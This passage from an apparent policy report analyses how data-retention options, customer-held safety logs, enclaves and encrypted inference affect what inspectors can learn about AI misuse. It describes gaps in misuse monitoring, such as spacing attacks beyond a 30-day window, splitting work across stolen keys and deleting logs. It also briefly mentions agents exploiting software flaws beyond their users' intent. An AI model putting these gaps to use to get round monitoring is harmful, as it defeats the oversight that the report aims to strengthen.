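Anthropic's rule covers everyone who uses a given model, apart from exempted customers, whereas OpenAI's covers only customers it has reason to worry about. For an inspector, Anthropic's approach better preserves evidence of misuse that nobody suspected at the time. OpenAI's approach exposes far fewer innocent users, but it starts logging only after a suspicion has arisen, so earlier requests are gone. The written notice would also give a dishonest customer time to change its behaviour or move to another provider. This matters less if the culprit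 is one of thousands of users of a customer's app, because that person may never hear about the notice.

### What an inspector could still establish

ZDR hinders inspectors most when they are investigating a known event. If the police want to know whether a model wrote a fraudulent email, they can't search the provider's logs for its text unless an exception applied. Metadata proves little about a customer such as an insurer, whose staff send thousands of requests a day.

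ZDR hinders an inspector most when the customer is the suspect. The customer, here the insurer, may still have a copy. If one of its employees wrote the email, the insurer has good reason to search its records and hand over what it finds. But an insurer that ran the fraud itself could delete those records, and under ZDR there may be no other copy.

The inspector would have to rely on classifier results to search for prohibited use. Suppose a customer sends a million requests, of which 100 are prohibited. A classifier catches 80 of them and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the rest, so only 7 per cent of its roughly 1,080 flags are real violations. A reviewer with the flagged text, which Anthropic may keep, could read the 1,080 requests and find the 80. Without that text, the inspector couldn't tell the violations from the false alarms, and could easily accuse an innocent customer. Nobody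 could recover the 20 that the classifier missed in either case.

ZDR has less effect on checking that the record is complete, because an inspector can still compare token totals, invoices and hours of chip time. But the inspector can't rerun a sample of requests to check that the recorded work took place, because the prompts no longer exist.

A dishonest provider could also use ZDR to hide its own use of a model, by attributing the work to a ZDR customer and saying that the contract had prevented it from keeping the text. An inspector could test this claim by asking for the contract, proof of the customer's payments and a record of when the provider switched ZDR on. Anthropic keeps an audit log of such changes for Claude Code. The inspector could then ask the customer whether its own token counts match the provider's.

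## Safety monitoring of logs held by the customer

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced a way to look for misuse over several weeks without keeping the customer's prompts and outputs. The customer stores the text in its own cloud account, and the provider's software searches it there. An inspector can request this customer-held log, whereas zero data retention (ZDR) left nothing to request. But the customer controls the storage, which is a serious weakness if the customer is the suspect.

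Both systems look for patterns that a classifier misses when it checks one request at a time. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's September threat report. In an operation against roughly 50 organisations, an AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

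### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI began offering Private Safety Processing to API customers in phases on 22 September 2026, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article in which the AI consultancy Convective summarises OpenAI's implementation guide.

When the insurer's claims handler asks a question, the model answers and a safety classifier checks the exchange. According to Convective, the system saves the exchange only if the classifier refers it or a sampling policy selects it. It then encrypts the prompt and output and writes them to the insurer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, set to expire after 30 days. The insurer must configure the storage so that nothing deletes the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

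The insurer can add its own encryption key so that OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record. The monitoring software still has to read the text, so it needs a way to use both keys.

If the software finds a suspicious pattern across related exchanges, the insurer receives the full alert, while OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can suspend the insurer's access based on that information, but its staff don't see the text unless the insurer shares it, for instance to appeal a suspension. The existing exception for images that may show child sexual abuse still applies.

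Because the system saves exchanges selectively, the log may contain only a small part of a campaign. If the classifier refers a fraction *f* of the requests and the sampling policy picks a fraction *s* of the rest, the share in the log is:

share = *f* + (1 − *f*) × *s*

Suppose the classifier refers one in ten of the campaign's requests and the policy samples one in a hundred of the rest. The log then contains about 11 per cent of the campaign. If the culprit words everything so innocently that the classifier refers nothing, the share falls to 1 per cent, and the chance that the log contains at least one of 60 requests is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45 per cent. A more sensitive classifier would catch more of these requests, but the insurer would also store more of its employees' ordinary work.

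OpenAI still lists ordinary ZDR as a separate control, so an inspector can't assume that every ZDR customer has such a log.

### Private Retention

OpenAI can also move a ZDR customer to Private Retention, formerly called Eyes Off. Private Retention uses the same automated monitoring, but OpenAI stores the encrypted logs itself, and its staff may read them only if the law requires it. OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of other requests in these logs.

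It is less clear who can decrypt these logs. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option in which it would store the content, encrypted with keys that the customer controls, and its staff would have no copy of those keys. Its current description of Private Retention mentions encryption and the legal exception, but not who holds the keys. An inspector with a court order would need to know, because if OpenAI can't decrypt the text without the customer, it can only hand over unreadable files. The exception for legally required review suggests that OpenAI expects to be able to read the logs in at least some cases.

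Private Retention is generally better for an inspector than a customer-held log, because one company has the records of all the affected customers, a preservation order could cover them, and customers can't delete them from their own storage accounts. A bank that wanted ZDR to keep its data off OpenAI's servers would much prefer the customer-held log.

Private Retention covers only three of OpenAI's interfaces, the two main text ones and the newer Decisions API. It doesn't cover image generation or live voice, although some form of ZDR is available for both. Neither arrangement covers batches, uploaded files or stored conversations.

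### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic offers Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) as an alternative to its 30-day rule from June. Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026) reported on 24 November that the first customers had it, and a day later Pogorelec described it as a public beta. EFS works on Anthropic's platform and through Amazon and Google, and Anthropic says Microsoft Foundry will follow.

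EFS customers can turn on three options separately: their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review. An inspector has to ask which options a customer uses, because a company that turned on only its own keys, for example, might still have its log on Anthropic's servers.

If the insurer turns on all three, its prompts and outputs go to its own account at Amazon or Google. Anthropic calls this material Sealed Safety Data and explains that "not stored" in its EFS documentation means not stored by Anthropic. According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy once the data reaches the customer's storage.

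The insurer decides who on its side may open the records. It may also be able to see when Anthropic's software opens them. Anthropic's guide *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)*, which isn't specific to EFS, says that the customer's cloud provider logs every operation Anthropic performs with the key.

The monitoring software reads a rolling window of traffic. Anthropic says the software looks for serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, and for signs of stolen credentials. It can also catch agents that go further than their users intended, such as one that exploits a software flaw to get into an internal database. When it finds something, it creates a Safety Case, which the insurer's security team can collect from its storage or through an API. Pogorelec reports that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and that staff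 at Anthropic and the cloud companies can't review the conversations behind it.

On Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google manages, the cloud company rather than Anthropic runs the safeguards, including monitoring, and the data never leaves that company's environment. An inspector with questions about an alert would have to start with Amazon or Google.

Reports differ on how long customers must keep the data. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models come with a new enterprise data* reported that customers could store it under their own retention policies. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* says customers must still keep it for 30 days, but on their own servers. The second account is more likely to be right, because Anthropic still lists 30-day retention as a requirement for its most capable models and offers EFS as a way to use them. In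 its announcement, Anthropic promises customers control over keys, access policies and audit logging, but doesn't mention retention policies.

Anthropic also doesn't say in its documentation whether its two-year retention of flagged sessions applies to EFS, where it otherwise promises to keep no copy. If it does, Anthropic would have a second record of the most suspicious sessions, and the customer couldn't delete that record. This would help an inspector but disappoint the banks that asked for EFS.

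Under EFS, Anthropic refuses new overnight batches and doesn't run sessions of its hosted agent service. A customer that uses its own key also can't use structured outputs, which force an answer into a fixed format, with the most capable models. The restriction on batches happens to help inspectors, because the customer has to send the same work as ordinary requests, which the monitoring software can read together with everything else. Under the older form of ZDR, a batch leaves a record with Anthropic for 29 days, while the customer's ordinary requests leave none. EFS doesn't block uploaded files or code that the model runs on Anthropic's machines, however, and Anthropic stores that data for its normal period.

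The table compares the three arrangements, with all of EFS's options turned on.

| | OpenAI: ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI: Private Retention | Anthropic: EFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | Customer's storage at Amazon or Microsoft | OpenAI's infrastructure | Customer's storage at Amazon or Google |
| Which requests it covers | Referred or sampled | Flagged or sampled | Apparently all |
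| Retention period | 30 days | Up to 30 days by default | Probably 30 days |
| What the provider learns from an alert | Category and severity | Category and severity | Not stated in the announcement |
| Whose staff may read the text | Customer's | OpenAI's, if the law requires it | Customer's |

### How much privacy and how much monitoring

Anthropic says EFS combines "the privacy of zero data retention (ZDR) with state-of-the-art safeguards". Customers get much more privacy than under the June rule, because Anthropic's employees can't browse the conversations and an intruder who copied Anthropic's databases wouldn't find any conversations in them.

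Customers get less protection than under ordinary ZDR, though. Under ordinary ZDR, the provider's systems hold the text only while answering, whereas both new systems keep it for weeks and let the provider's software access it again. Convective points out that OpenAI's promise is about personnel, and that automated systems still process the content. Customers therefore have to trust whoever can change those systems. For example, an engineer could alter the monitoring software so that its alerts include a sentence from the prompt.

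When OpenAI previewed its system, outsiders had no way to check that its staff couldn't read the text, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper, but a customer also needs evidence that the software in use matches the description. Hardware can provide some of this evidence through remote attestation, a signed statement of which software it is running. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who leads OpenAI's engineering work on private infrastructure, argues that such techniques give stronger guarantees than policy alone. The talk also lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change its detection software as attackers adapt, and customers would have to check each new version.

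The monitoring can also miss slow attacks. A 30-day window covers at most a third of a 90-day campaign, so a patient attacker can space related requests too far apart for the software to compare. Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information.

Attackers can also split their work across several companies, for example by using API keys stolen from five firms for a fifth of an attack each. A provider that stored all five firms' requests could compare them. If the requests are in five separate logs under five sets of encryption keys, the monitoring software would have to read across all of them to find the connection. Both companies say they want to detect misuse across accounts, but neither says in its announcement whether the software compares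 text from different customers. If it doesn't, OpenAI might receive five low-severity alerts with no obvious link between them. Where Amazon runs the safeguards for Bedrock, Anthropic can't connect activity there with requests to its own API.

### When the customer reviews its own alerts

In both systems, only the customer can routinely compare an alert with the conversation behind it. Gogia said that under OpenAI's approach, the customer holds the case and the provider holds the alert. In August, Gogia contrasted this with Anthropic's wish to have enough content to investigate a case itself. Anthropic has since moved most of the way to OpenAI's position with EFS.

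Whether this works depends on who the culprit is. If a thief is using the insurer's stolen key, the insurer wants to catch the thief and is better placed than the provider to recognise strange traffic. The same is usually true of a dishonest employee, unless that employee also handles the alerts. The insurer has more mixed interests if its own agent has broken into another company's systems, because reporting the break-in could lead to a lawsuit. If the insurer's management is running a fraud, it mainly learns from the alerts that the fraud has been detected.

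OpenAI is in a difficult position when it can't check a customer's innocent explanation for an alert. If OpenAI receives a high-severity alert about hacking, the customer might reply that it was testing its own network with permission. Reading the conversation might quickly show whether that is true, but the customer can refuse to share it. OpenAI then has to accept the explanation or suspend a customer that may have done nothing wrong.

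The companies answer that the customer's own staff are often the right reviewers. Anthropic agrees that human review helps by confirming real misuse and ruling out false alarms, but companies in regulated industries already have cleared staff for this work and have monitored their own employees for years. A Wells Fargo statement in the announcement describes the division of work: "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection."

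This works well against stolen keys and rogue employees, but not against a dishonest customer. OpenAI can partly address that by suspending access based on an alert alone or by imposing Safety Retention, which allows its staff to read flagged content, but it can do either only after the first alert.

The design also reflects who helped shape it. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers and its cloud partners. Representatives of eight large American financial institutions, all from one industry group, helped decide who would hold the data and keys, and when a human could look at the data, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*. Those questions matter to a bank, but an inspector would also have asked what happens if the bank deletes the log.

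### What an inspector gains and loses

For an inspector investigating a known event, these systems can be much better than ordinary ZDR. If the police want to know whether somebody at the insurer used the model to write a fraudulent email, the insurer's storage may still hold the full text under EFS. Under Private Safety Processing, it will hold the text only if the classifier referred it or the policy sampled it. Gogia says OpenAI's system isn't a forensic record for businesses and that OpenAI doesn't claim it is.

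The alerts may also speed up detection, and late detection is often the main reason that logs are gone when an investigator arrives. If the insurer learns of a break-in within five days, it has about 25 days to copy the relevant records before they expire. Someone has to make that copy, because neither company stated in its announcement that an alert pauses deletion. An inspector who hears of the alert two months later may find the Safety Case but not the related conversation.

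Customer-held logs make it harder to search for prohibited use across all customers. An inspector can request a central log from the provider once, but customer-held logs are spread across thousands of accounts, under different keys and access rules and often in different countries. Suppose each customer keeps records for 30 days, and an inspector needs logs from 2,000 customers and can deal with 100 a day. The first customers still have all the records that existed at the start, but those reached on day 20 have only about 10 days' worth. On average, about a third of the original records expire before the inspector reaches them.

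The inspector could avoid most of this loss by having the provider send all 2,000 customers a preservation notice on the first day. The inspector could then start with the 50 customers for which the provider's software had raised high-severity alerts about the relevant kind of misuse. This would miss any misuse the software didn't recognise, so to estimate total misuse, the inspector would also have to check a random sample of the other 1,950.

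The spread of records sometimes helps. If a French hospital uses ZDR, a French inspector has no ordinary prompts to read. If the hospital moves to EFS and stores the records in France, they fall within the inspector's jurisdiction even though the provider is American. The hospital also avoids some of the argument over whether Anthropic may keep patient notes for its own purposes. But it then holds another log of health data, and under the GDPR it must justify keeping that log for 30 days.

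### Whether the customer could delete or change the log

According to Convective, customers of OpenAI's system must not delete records before they expire. This rule concerns how storage is configured, and an administrator with full control of the account can normally change the configuration. A customer that encrypts the records with its own key may not need to delete them, because destroying the key makes the whole log unreadable at once.

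Write-once storage, which Amazon, Microsoft and Google already sell, is a partial remedy. Even the account's owner can't delete or overwrite a file in it until a set date. An agreement on AI use could require customers to keep their safety logs in such storage and leave the encryption key with a third party. A dishonest customer couldn't then destroy the evidence after hearing about an inspection, but it could still keep its activity out of the log by using another model.

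American investigators could also ask the cloud company to preserve the insurer's records. A company that stores data for the public probably has to comply with such a request under section 2703(f), so it could save a copy even if the insurer later deleted its own records, though the copy would be of little use without the key.

An inspector can use OpenAI's index to detect deletions. If the index lists 4,000 records for the insurer over the past 30 days and the storage account contains only 3,900, the inspector knows 100 are missing and can ask why. But the index only covers the exchanges that the system selected for storage. It also wouldn't reveal that someone had altered a record, unless it included a cryptographic commitment, a short value that no longer matches if the record changes.

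EFS allows a broader check if it stores everything. The provider's invoice shows how many tokens the customer paid for. If it shows 50 million and the log accounts for only 46 million, after allowing for uploaded files and other features outside EFS, then 8 per cent of the traffic is missing. The customer can't easily hide the gap, because the provider issues the invoice. This check doesn't work with OpenAI's customer-held logs, which are supposed to leave out most requests.

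These comparisons can expose a gap in a stored log, but they can't prove that the log is complete, because a matching index or invoice shows only that the customer has kept what the provider's systems recorded. If the provider ran a request for itself and left it out of its records, there would be no index entry or invoice, and no customer would have a copy. An inspector who suspects the provider would still have to account for what the provider's chips were doing.

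## Encrypted inference that the provider cannot read

Private Safety Processing keeps stored prompts in the customer's cloud account, but OpenAI's servers still have to read each prompt to answer it. Apple, Google and Meta run some of their AI features on servers designed to keep even their own administrators from reading prompts. These servers process the text in an enclave, an area of a computer whose contents the hardware hides from the operator. Homomorphic encryption would go further by letting a server compute on text without decrypting it, but it is still far too slow for the best models. An inspector can read almost no text in either kind of system, though an enclave can provide good evidence of which software handled the requests.

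### Why ordinary encryption isn't enough

An insurer's software encrypts a claims handler's question before sending it to the AI provider, usually with TLS, the protocol that also protects web pages. TLS stops anyone between the two companies from reading the question, but the provider can read it because it holds the key at its end of the connection. A load balancer, which distributes requests among servers, often decrypts the question at the edge of the data centre. Encryption at rest has a similar limit. It protects files if somebody steals the disk they are stored on, but the provider's software has the key because it needs to open the files.

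A provider can promise not to log what it decrypts. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which introduced the company's enclave system in 2024, outsiders generally can't check such a promise, and a provider may break it by accident. A software update might start logging prompts, or a load balancer might record thousands of requests while engineers trace a fault. Administrators also have broad access to servers during an outage, and anyone who steals their passwords gets the same access.

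Messaging apps avoid these problems with end-to-end encryption, in which only the users' devices hold the keys. This works because the server can deliver a message without decrypting it. A server running an AI model, however, needs the text in readable form while it generates the answer. An enclave confines that readable text to an isolated part of the machine.

### How a phone checks an enclave

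According to the *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, France's cybersecurity agency, an enclave shares its processor and memory with the rest of the computer and relies on measures such as memory encryption to stay separate. Remote users can't see any of this, so they need remote attestation, a statement, signed by the hardware, of what software it is running.

Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a white paper last updated in October 2026, describes the process. When a server starts, its AMD processor calculates a measurement of the software, a short value that changes if anyone alters the program. A user's phone then connects and sends a random number. The enclave creates a new public and private key pair, and the processor signs a report that covers the measurement, the public key and the random number.

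The phone checks the signature using an AMD key built into the app, which shows that a genuine AMD chip produced the report. The random number shows that the report is new. The phone also checks that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has recorded the software's measurement in a log that allows additions but no changes. If any check fails, the phone sends no messages.

If the checks succeed, the phone encrypts the request so that only the enclave can open it. The model runs, and the enclave encrypts the answer for the phone. The software keeps no copy of the conversation, so the phone has to resend the history with each new question.

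### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

When a request to Apple Intelligence, Apple's set of AI features, is too demanding for a phone or laptop, Private Cloud Compute handles it. The device checks that the software on a small group of servers matches a public list, then encrypts the request for those servers. Apple's load balancers pass the request on but have no key to decrypt it. The server deletes the user's data after answering. It also encrypts its disk with a key that it never saves and replaces at every restart, so restarting makes any text left there by mistake unreadable.

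Apple says the system "doesn't even include a general-purpose logging mechanism". Only logs and metrics that Apple has specified and reviewed in advance can leave a server. Administrators can't log in remotely or use debugging tools, even during an outage, and they can't load extra software onto a running server.

Apple also hides who sent a request. A relay run by another company removes the device's network address, and a single-use credential shows, without identifying the device, that it may use the service. This is meant to stop an attacker who controls one server from steering a particular person's requests to it.

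Apple records the measurement of every production release in a public log and publishes the software within 90 days. An inspector can therefore see immediately that a program has changed, but may wait up to 90 days to learn what changed.

In 2026, Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, using Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the same rules on logging and access apply there, and Apple still decides which software its devices will trust. But the full set of protections wasn't ready at launch, and Apple planned to phase it in over a summer preview.

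### How Google and Meta differ

Google uses its system, Private AI Compute, for Pixel phone features such as recording summaries, according to TechInformed's *Google launches Private AI Compute for cloud Gemini with on-device level privacy*. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes rules much like Apple's. The system discards a user's data at the end of the session, and administrators cannot access that data even in an emergency. By default, no data can leave through logs, monitoring tools or the memory copies that programs make when they crash. Google can see usage statistics only as anonymous totals.

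The main difference is that Google does more of the checking itself. Its servers compare one another's software with reference values that Google holds, and servers that pass receive a secret key. A user's phone accepts a server that can show it has this key. An outside auditor reviewed the design before the launch in November 2025, and Google publishes the measurements of its programs. Google planned to let outside experts examine the attestation evidence later, but they couldn't at launch, so users had to take more on trust than Apple's users did.

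WhatsApp uses Meta's system to summarise messages and suggest replies. The system also supports a private mode for talking to Meta's AI, according to PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box*. Meta allows more logging than Apple does. An application can write anything to a log inside the enclave, but a filter lets out only the log entries that match an approved pattern. The filter's rules are part of the measured software, so Meta can't loosen them without changing the measurement. Meta's staff can't log in to the enclaves, but they can run a limited set of diagnostic commands.

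Some text leaves Meta's enclaves. If a question needs current information, the model writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta's ordinary systems, which pass it to a search engine. The model can send up to five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long. Users can switch searching off. Meta doesn't link the queries to the user's identity, but a query about a rare illness in a named village could still identify someone.

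### What the protection costs

Confidential computing, the industry's name for work done in enclaves, needn't slow a model down much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025) reports that Nvidia's H100 lost 4 to 8 per cent of its throughput, the amount of text a server can process in a given time. The loss shrank when the server handled longer inputs or more requests at once. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports the same pattern on the newer H200.

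*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) reports a larger loss on a single H100. Total output fell from 1,459 to 1,239 tokens per second for one small model, and from 994 to 820 for a larger one. A provider would need 18 or 21 per cent more GPUs to serve the same traffic, depending on the model. The first token also took 22 or 28 per cent longer to arrive.

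The software around the model seems to explain much of the variation in performance loss. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports a loss on Nvidia's B200 of 1 to 3 per cent with a good configuration and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software. Every instruction from the main processor to the GPU crosses an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In a test that sent about 181 instructions for each step of text generation, encryption made a step take 2.4 times as long. When the software bundled the instructions together, encryption made the step only 4 per cent longer. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential computing vendor, so they have an interest in low figures, but they ran each test with and without encryption on the same machine.

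For most providers, losing access to their own servers is probably a bigger problem than needing a few per cent more hardware. Engineers have to diagnose faults without seeing the requests that caused them, and abuse teams can't read suspicious conversations.

### What an enclave can't guarantee

Enclaves depend on hardware that sometimes has flaws. Meta acknowledges that researchers have bypassed enclave protections in some circumstances, and AMD doesn't promise to prevent every indirect leak of information. An attacker with physical access to a machine is also harder to keep out than one working over a network. Companies update their software and guard their buildings, which reduces these risks but doesn't remove them.

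Users also have to trust the chip maker. A WhatsApp user's phone accepts an attestation because its signature is backed by an AMD key. The phone would accept a false attestation if it were signed by AMD or by someone who had stolen its keys. Meta excludes collusion with its hardware suppliers from the list of attacks its system is meant to resist.

Apple designs the chips in its own data centres, and Google designs the processors that run its models. Their users therefore depend on one company for both the service and the hardware used to verify it. Apple's expansion into Google's data centres reduces this dependence. For components that could leak user data, Apple requires attestation based on at least two independent vendors, so a single dishonest vendor could not get a phone to accept a false attestation.

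Finally, attestation identifies a program but doesn't show that it is safe. If Apple published software that mistakenly leaked prompts through an approved metric, phones would still accept the software because its measurement would be on the public list. Somebody has to read the software to find such a mistake. The security firm NCC Group (2025) included logging and metrics in its audit of WhatsApp's message summaries, but an audit covers only the version the auditors saw.

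### Computing on text that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on a prompt while it stays encrypted, without relying on protected hardware. In a toy version, a client wants a server to add 20 and 22 without seeing either number. The client adds a secret 1,000 to each and sends 1,020 and 1,022. The server returns their sum, 2,042, and the client subtracts 2,000 to get 42. The server can still tell that the numbers differ by 2, and the method doesn't work for multiplication. Real schemes hide such relationships and support both addition and multiplication.

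Running a language model mostly involves addition and multiplication. Researchers replace the remaining steps with polynomials, which need only those two operations and give nearly the same result. But an encrypted number can go through only a limited number of successive multiplications before the server has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. A large model requires bootstrapping many times.

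*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the fastest recent results. Llama-3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, processed a prompt of 128 encrypted tokens in 21.6 seconds on eight Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 GPUs and in 85.3 seconds on one. A prompt of 128 tokens is only a short paragraph, much shorter than a policyholder's letter and the policy it refers to.

These times cover only reading the prompt. The model then has to write its answer one token at a time. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports a little under 100 seconds per token with the same model, and *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) reports 33 seconds per token with a similar model on eight GPUs. Slides from the latter project, with the same title, report 1 second per token on newer GPUs. At that speed, a 400-token answer (about 300 words) would take about seven minutes,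 compared with 11 hours at 100 seconds per token.

Park and colleagues save time by encrypting only part of the conversation. Their January version accepts 4,096 tokens but encrypts only the last 128. In the slides, they say encrypting everything is impractical. An insurer using this version would have to put the sensitive details in those last 128 tokens and let the provider read the rest.

In most systems, the user's device also has to decrypt each new token and send it back before the server can continue. Kanpak and Unat (2026) avoided this in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* by keeping the whole process on the server. But each token took 544 seconds on an H100, even with GPT-2 small, a tiny model from 2019.

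*SoK* (Al Badawi, Alexandru and colleagues, 2026) surveys 20 systems, none of which ran a model with more than 8 billion parameters. It estimates that encrypted inference is about 10,000 times slower than ordinary inference. If encrypted inference became ten times faster every year, closing that gap for small models would take four years. Llama 3.1 405B, already two years old, is about 50 times as large as the biggest model in the survey, and part of the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. Homomorphic encryption is therefore unlikely to hide the use of frontier models from inspectors soon.

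If encrypted inference became practical, it would be a bigger obstacle to monitoring than enclaves are. The provider would still see the length of a prompt and the running time. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats both as public. But if the provider ran a misuse classifier on the encrypted text, the result would be encrypted too, and only the user could read it. Software in an enclave, by contrast, can read a prompt, recognise that it is prohibited and refuse to answer.

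### What an inspector could still get

Police investigating whether someone used an enclave service to write a fraudulent email may find the text on the user's device, but they won't find it on the provider's servers. WhatsApp users can export a report of their requests and answers, along with the attestation details, but these reports are off by default and leave out messages that are no longer available. The attestation covers only the software, so it wouldn't reveal that a user had edited the text.

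The provider has some other records:

| Record | What an inspector could learn | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Request counts and GPU use | How busy the service was | No content, and usually no link to an account |
| Connection times | When people used the service | Relays often hide the device's address |
| Credentials issued | The most requests an account could have sent | The provider may not keep a history |
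| Software measurements | Which program ran and when it changed | No explanation of what the program does |
| Published software | What the program could filter, log or send out | Publication may come after the program is already in use |

The credentials could be the most useful of these for studying one suspect. Apple, Google and Meta separate a user's identity from the request, but a service still has to decide who is entitled to a credential. If each credential allows 20 requests and an account received three, it sent at most 60 requests. An inspector could rule out a campaign of thousands of requests from that account, but couldn't tell whether it sent any.

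For some features, after a load balancer picks a server, the phone may connect to it through Meta's own network, which lets Meta see the phone's network address. An inspector could then learn that a certain address connected at a certain time, but not what the user asked.

If a court ordered Apple to start logging requests, the company would have to release new software. Apple devices would accept that software only if its measurement appeared in the public log, and researchers could inspect the program within 90 days. Apple also couldn't easily log one suspect's requests, because its servers do not identify who sent each one. These constraints protect users from secret surveillance, but they also prevent investigators from quietly collecting evidence about a single criminal.

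### Attestation as evidence for an inspector

Because attestation shows which program ran, it can also show that the program included a safety filter. If a law required AI services to refuse requests for help with biological weapons, an inspector checking an ordinary service would largely have to take the provider's word that a particular classifier was running in March. With an enclave, the inspector could read the program, calculate its measurement and look for the same value in the March attestation records. A match would show that the classifier was part of the program, provided the hardware was sound.

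Meta's system already has some of what this would require. It can run classifiers inside the enclave, and the public log includes separate entries for the thresholds and database used for integrity checks. Meta has designed the system so that its staff can't work out a classifier's result, even from the amount of data passing between servers. A filter of this kind supports Tetali's argument against the common assumption that providers need broad access to users' data to prevent misuse.

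An inspector would still need access to everything that affects the filter's decisions. Meta lets eligible researchers examine its programs but keeps its models and their standing instructions private. The log would show that Meta had replaced a model, but not whether the new one was better at recognising weapons requests. A law could give the inspector confidential access to the model for testing.

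The enclave could also export counts of the requests it received and refused. If refusals suddenly fell from 1,000 a day to 10 while traffic stayed the same, the inspector would have a reason to investigate. The inspector couldn't tell from these counts which refusals were false alarms or how many prohibited requests the filter had missed. Studying those errors would require the attested program to keep some text, perhaps in a sealed log that only another approved program could analyse. The provider couldn't add such logging in secret, because the public log would reveal that the program had changed.

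However, attestation covers only the servers that take part. A provider could run an approved filter in its enclaves and offer the same model without a filter on ordinary servers. Apple keeps a ledger of the Google Cloud hardware in its system, but such a ledger can't reveal machines that a provider has left out.

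## Models run on personal devices and private servers

When someone runs a model on their own phone, or a company runs one on its own servers, no outside provider receives the requests or can log them. Developers are in much the same position when a government installs their models on a closed network. Any record belongs to the machine's owner, who may also be the suspect in an investigation. The best downloadable models are several months behind the best closed ones, which people can use only through a provider. Until the downloadable models catch up, this gap limits what people can do with AI without a provider seeing it.

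### Which models fit on which machines

A machine has to hold a model's weights in memory to run it at a useful speed. For a model with *N* billion parameters stored at *b* bits each, the weights need about:

*N* × *b* / 8 GB

Developers often publish weights at 16 bits per parameter, but users can compress them to 4 bits, or half a byte, with a modest loss of quality. A model with 8 billion parameters then needs 4 GB of memory, which leaves room for the operating system and other apps on a phone with 12 GB. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 GB even at 4 bits, so it requires a server.

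| Model | Parameters | Weights at 16 bits | Weights at 4 bits | Machine that can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical small model | 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB | Recent phone |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | 62 GB | 15.5 GB | PC with a 32 GB gaming GPU |
| Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 35B | 35 billion | 70 GB | 17.5 GB | PC with a 32 GB gaming GPU |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB | Workstation with 128 GB |
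| Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 397B | 397 billion | 794 GB | 199 GB | Server with four 80 GB GPUs |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 500 GB | Server with eight 80 GB GPUs |
| Moonshot's Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB | Server with eight 288 GB GPUs |

The formula leaves out key/value tensors. These take up about half a megabyte per token in Llama 3.1 405B, so a conversation of 100,000 tokens needs 52 GB on top of the 203 GB for the model's weights at 4 bits.

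Memory also limits speed, because the chip has to read the weights from memory again for each token it writes. Gemma 4 31B uses nearly all of its weights each time, so a laptop that reads 100 GB per second could write at most six tokens per second with it. Qwen 3.5 35B is slightly larger but uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, or 1.5 GB, which raises the limit to about 67 tokens per second. Models designed this way can be quick on an ordinary laptop if it has enough memory.

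### Phones and laptops

Apple's built-in model from 2025 has about 3 billion parameters stored at roughly 2 bits each, so its weights take up less than 1 GB. If the insurer's claims handler uses a model like this to summarise a policyholder's letter, the text stays on the laptop, although some features send harder requests to a cloud service. The summary may survive in an email or a document, but often nothing shows that a model wrote it.

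People can also install a chat program and download a model for it. These programs usually save conversations on the disk so the user can return to them, and an automatic backup may copy them to a cloud company. Police with a warrant could then get the conversations from that company, unless the user had encrypted the backup with a key the company doesn't hold.

### Downloaded models on a company's own servers

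A hospital that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to decide whether an outside provider may keep its patients' notes. It still has duties under the GDPR, and from December 2027 it may have to keep logs under the AI Act if it uses the model in a high-risk system. But the hospital decides what its software records, and nobody else has a copy. An inspector therefore has no provider's invoice or index to compare with the hospital's log.

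The owner also decides whether to monitor for abuse. A hospital might install a classifier to detect misuse, but a criminal wouldn't. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) notes that users can also remove the guardrails that developers build into open-weight models, whose weights are public.

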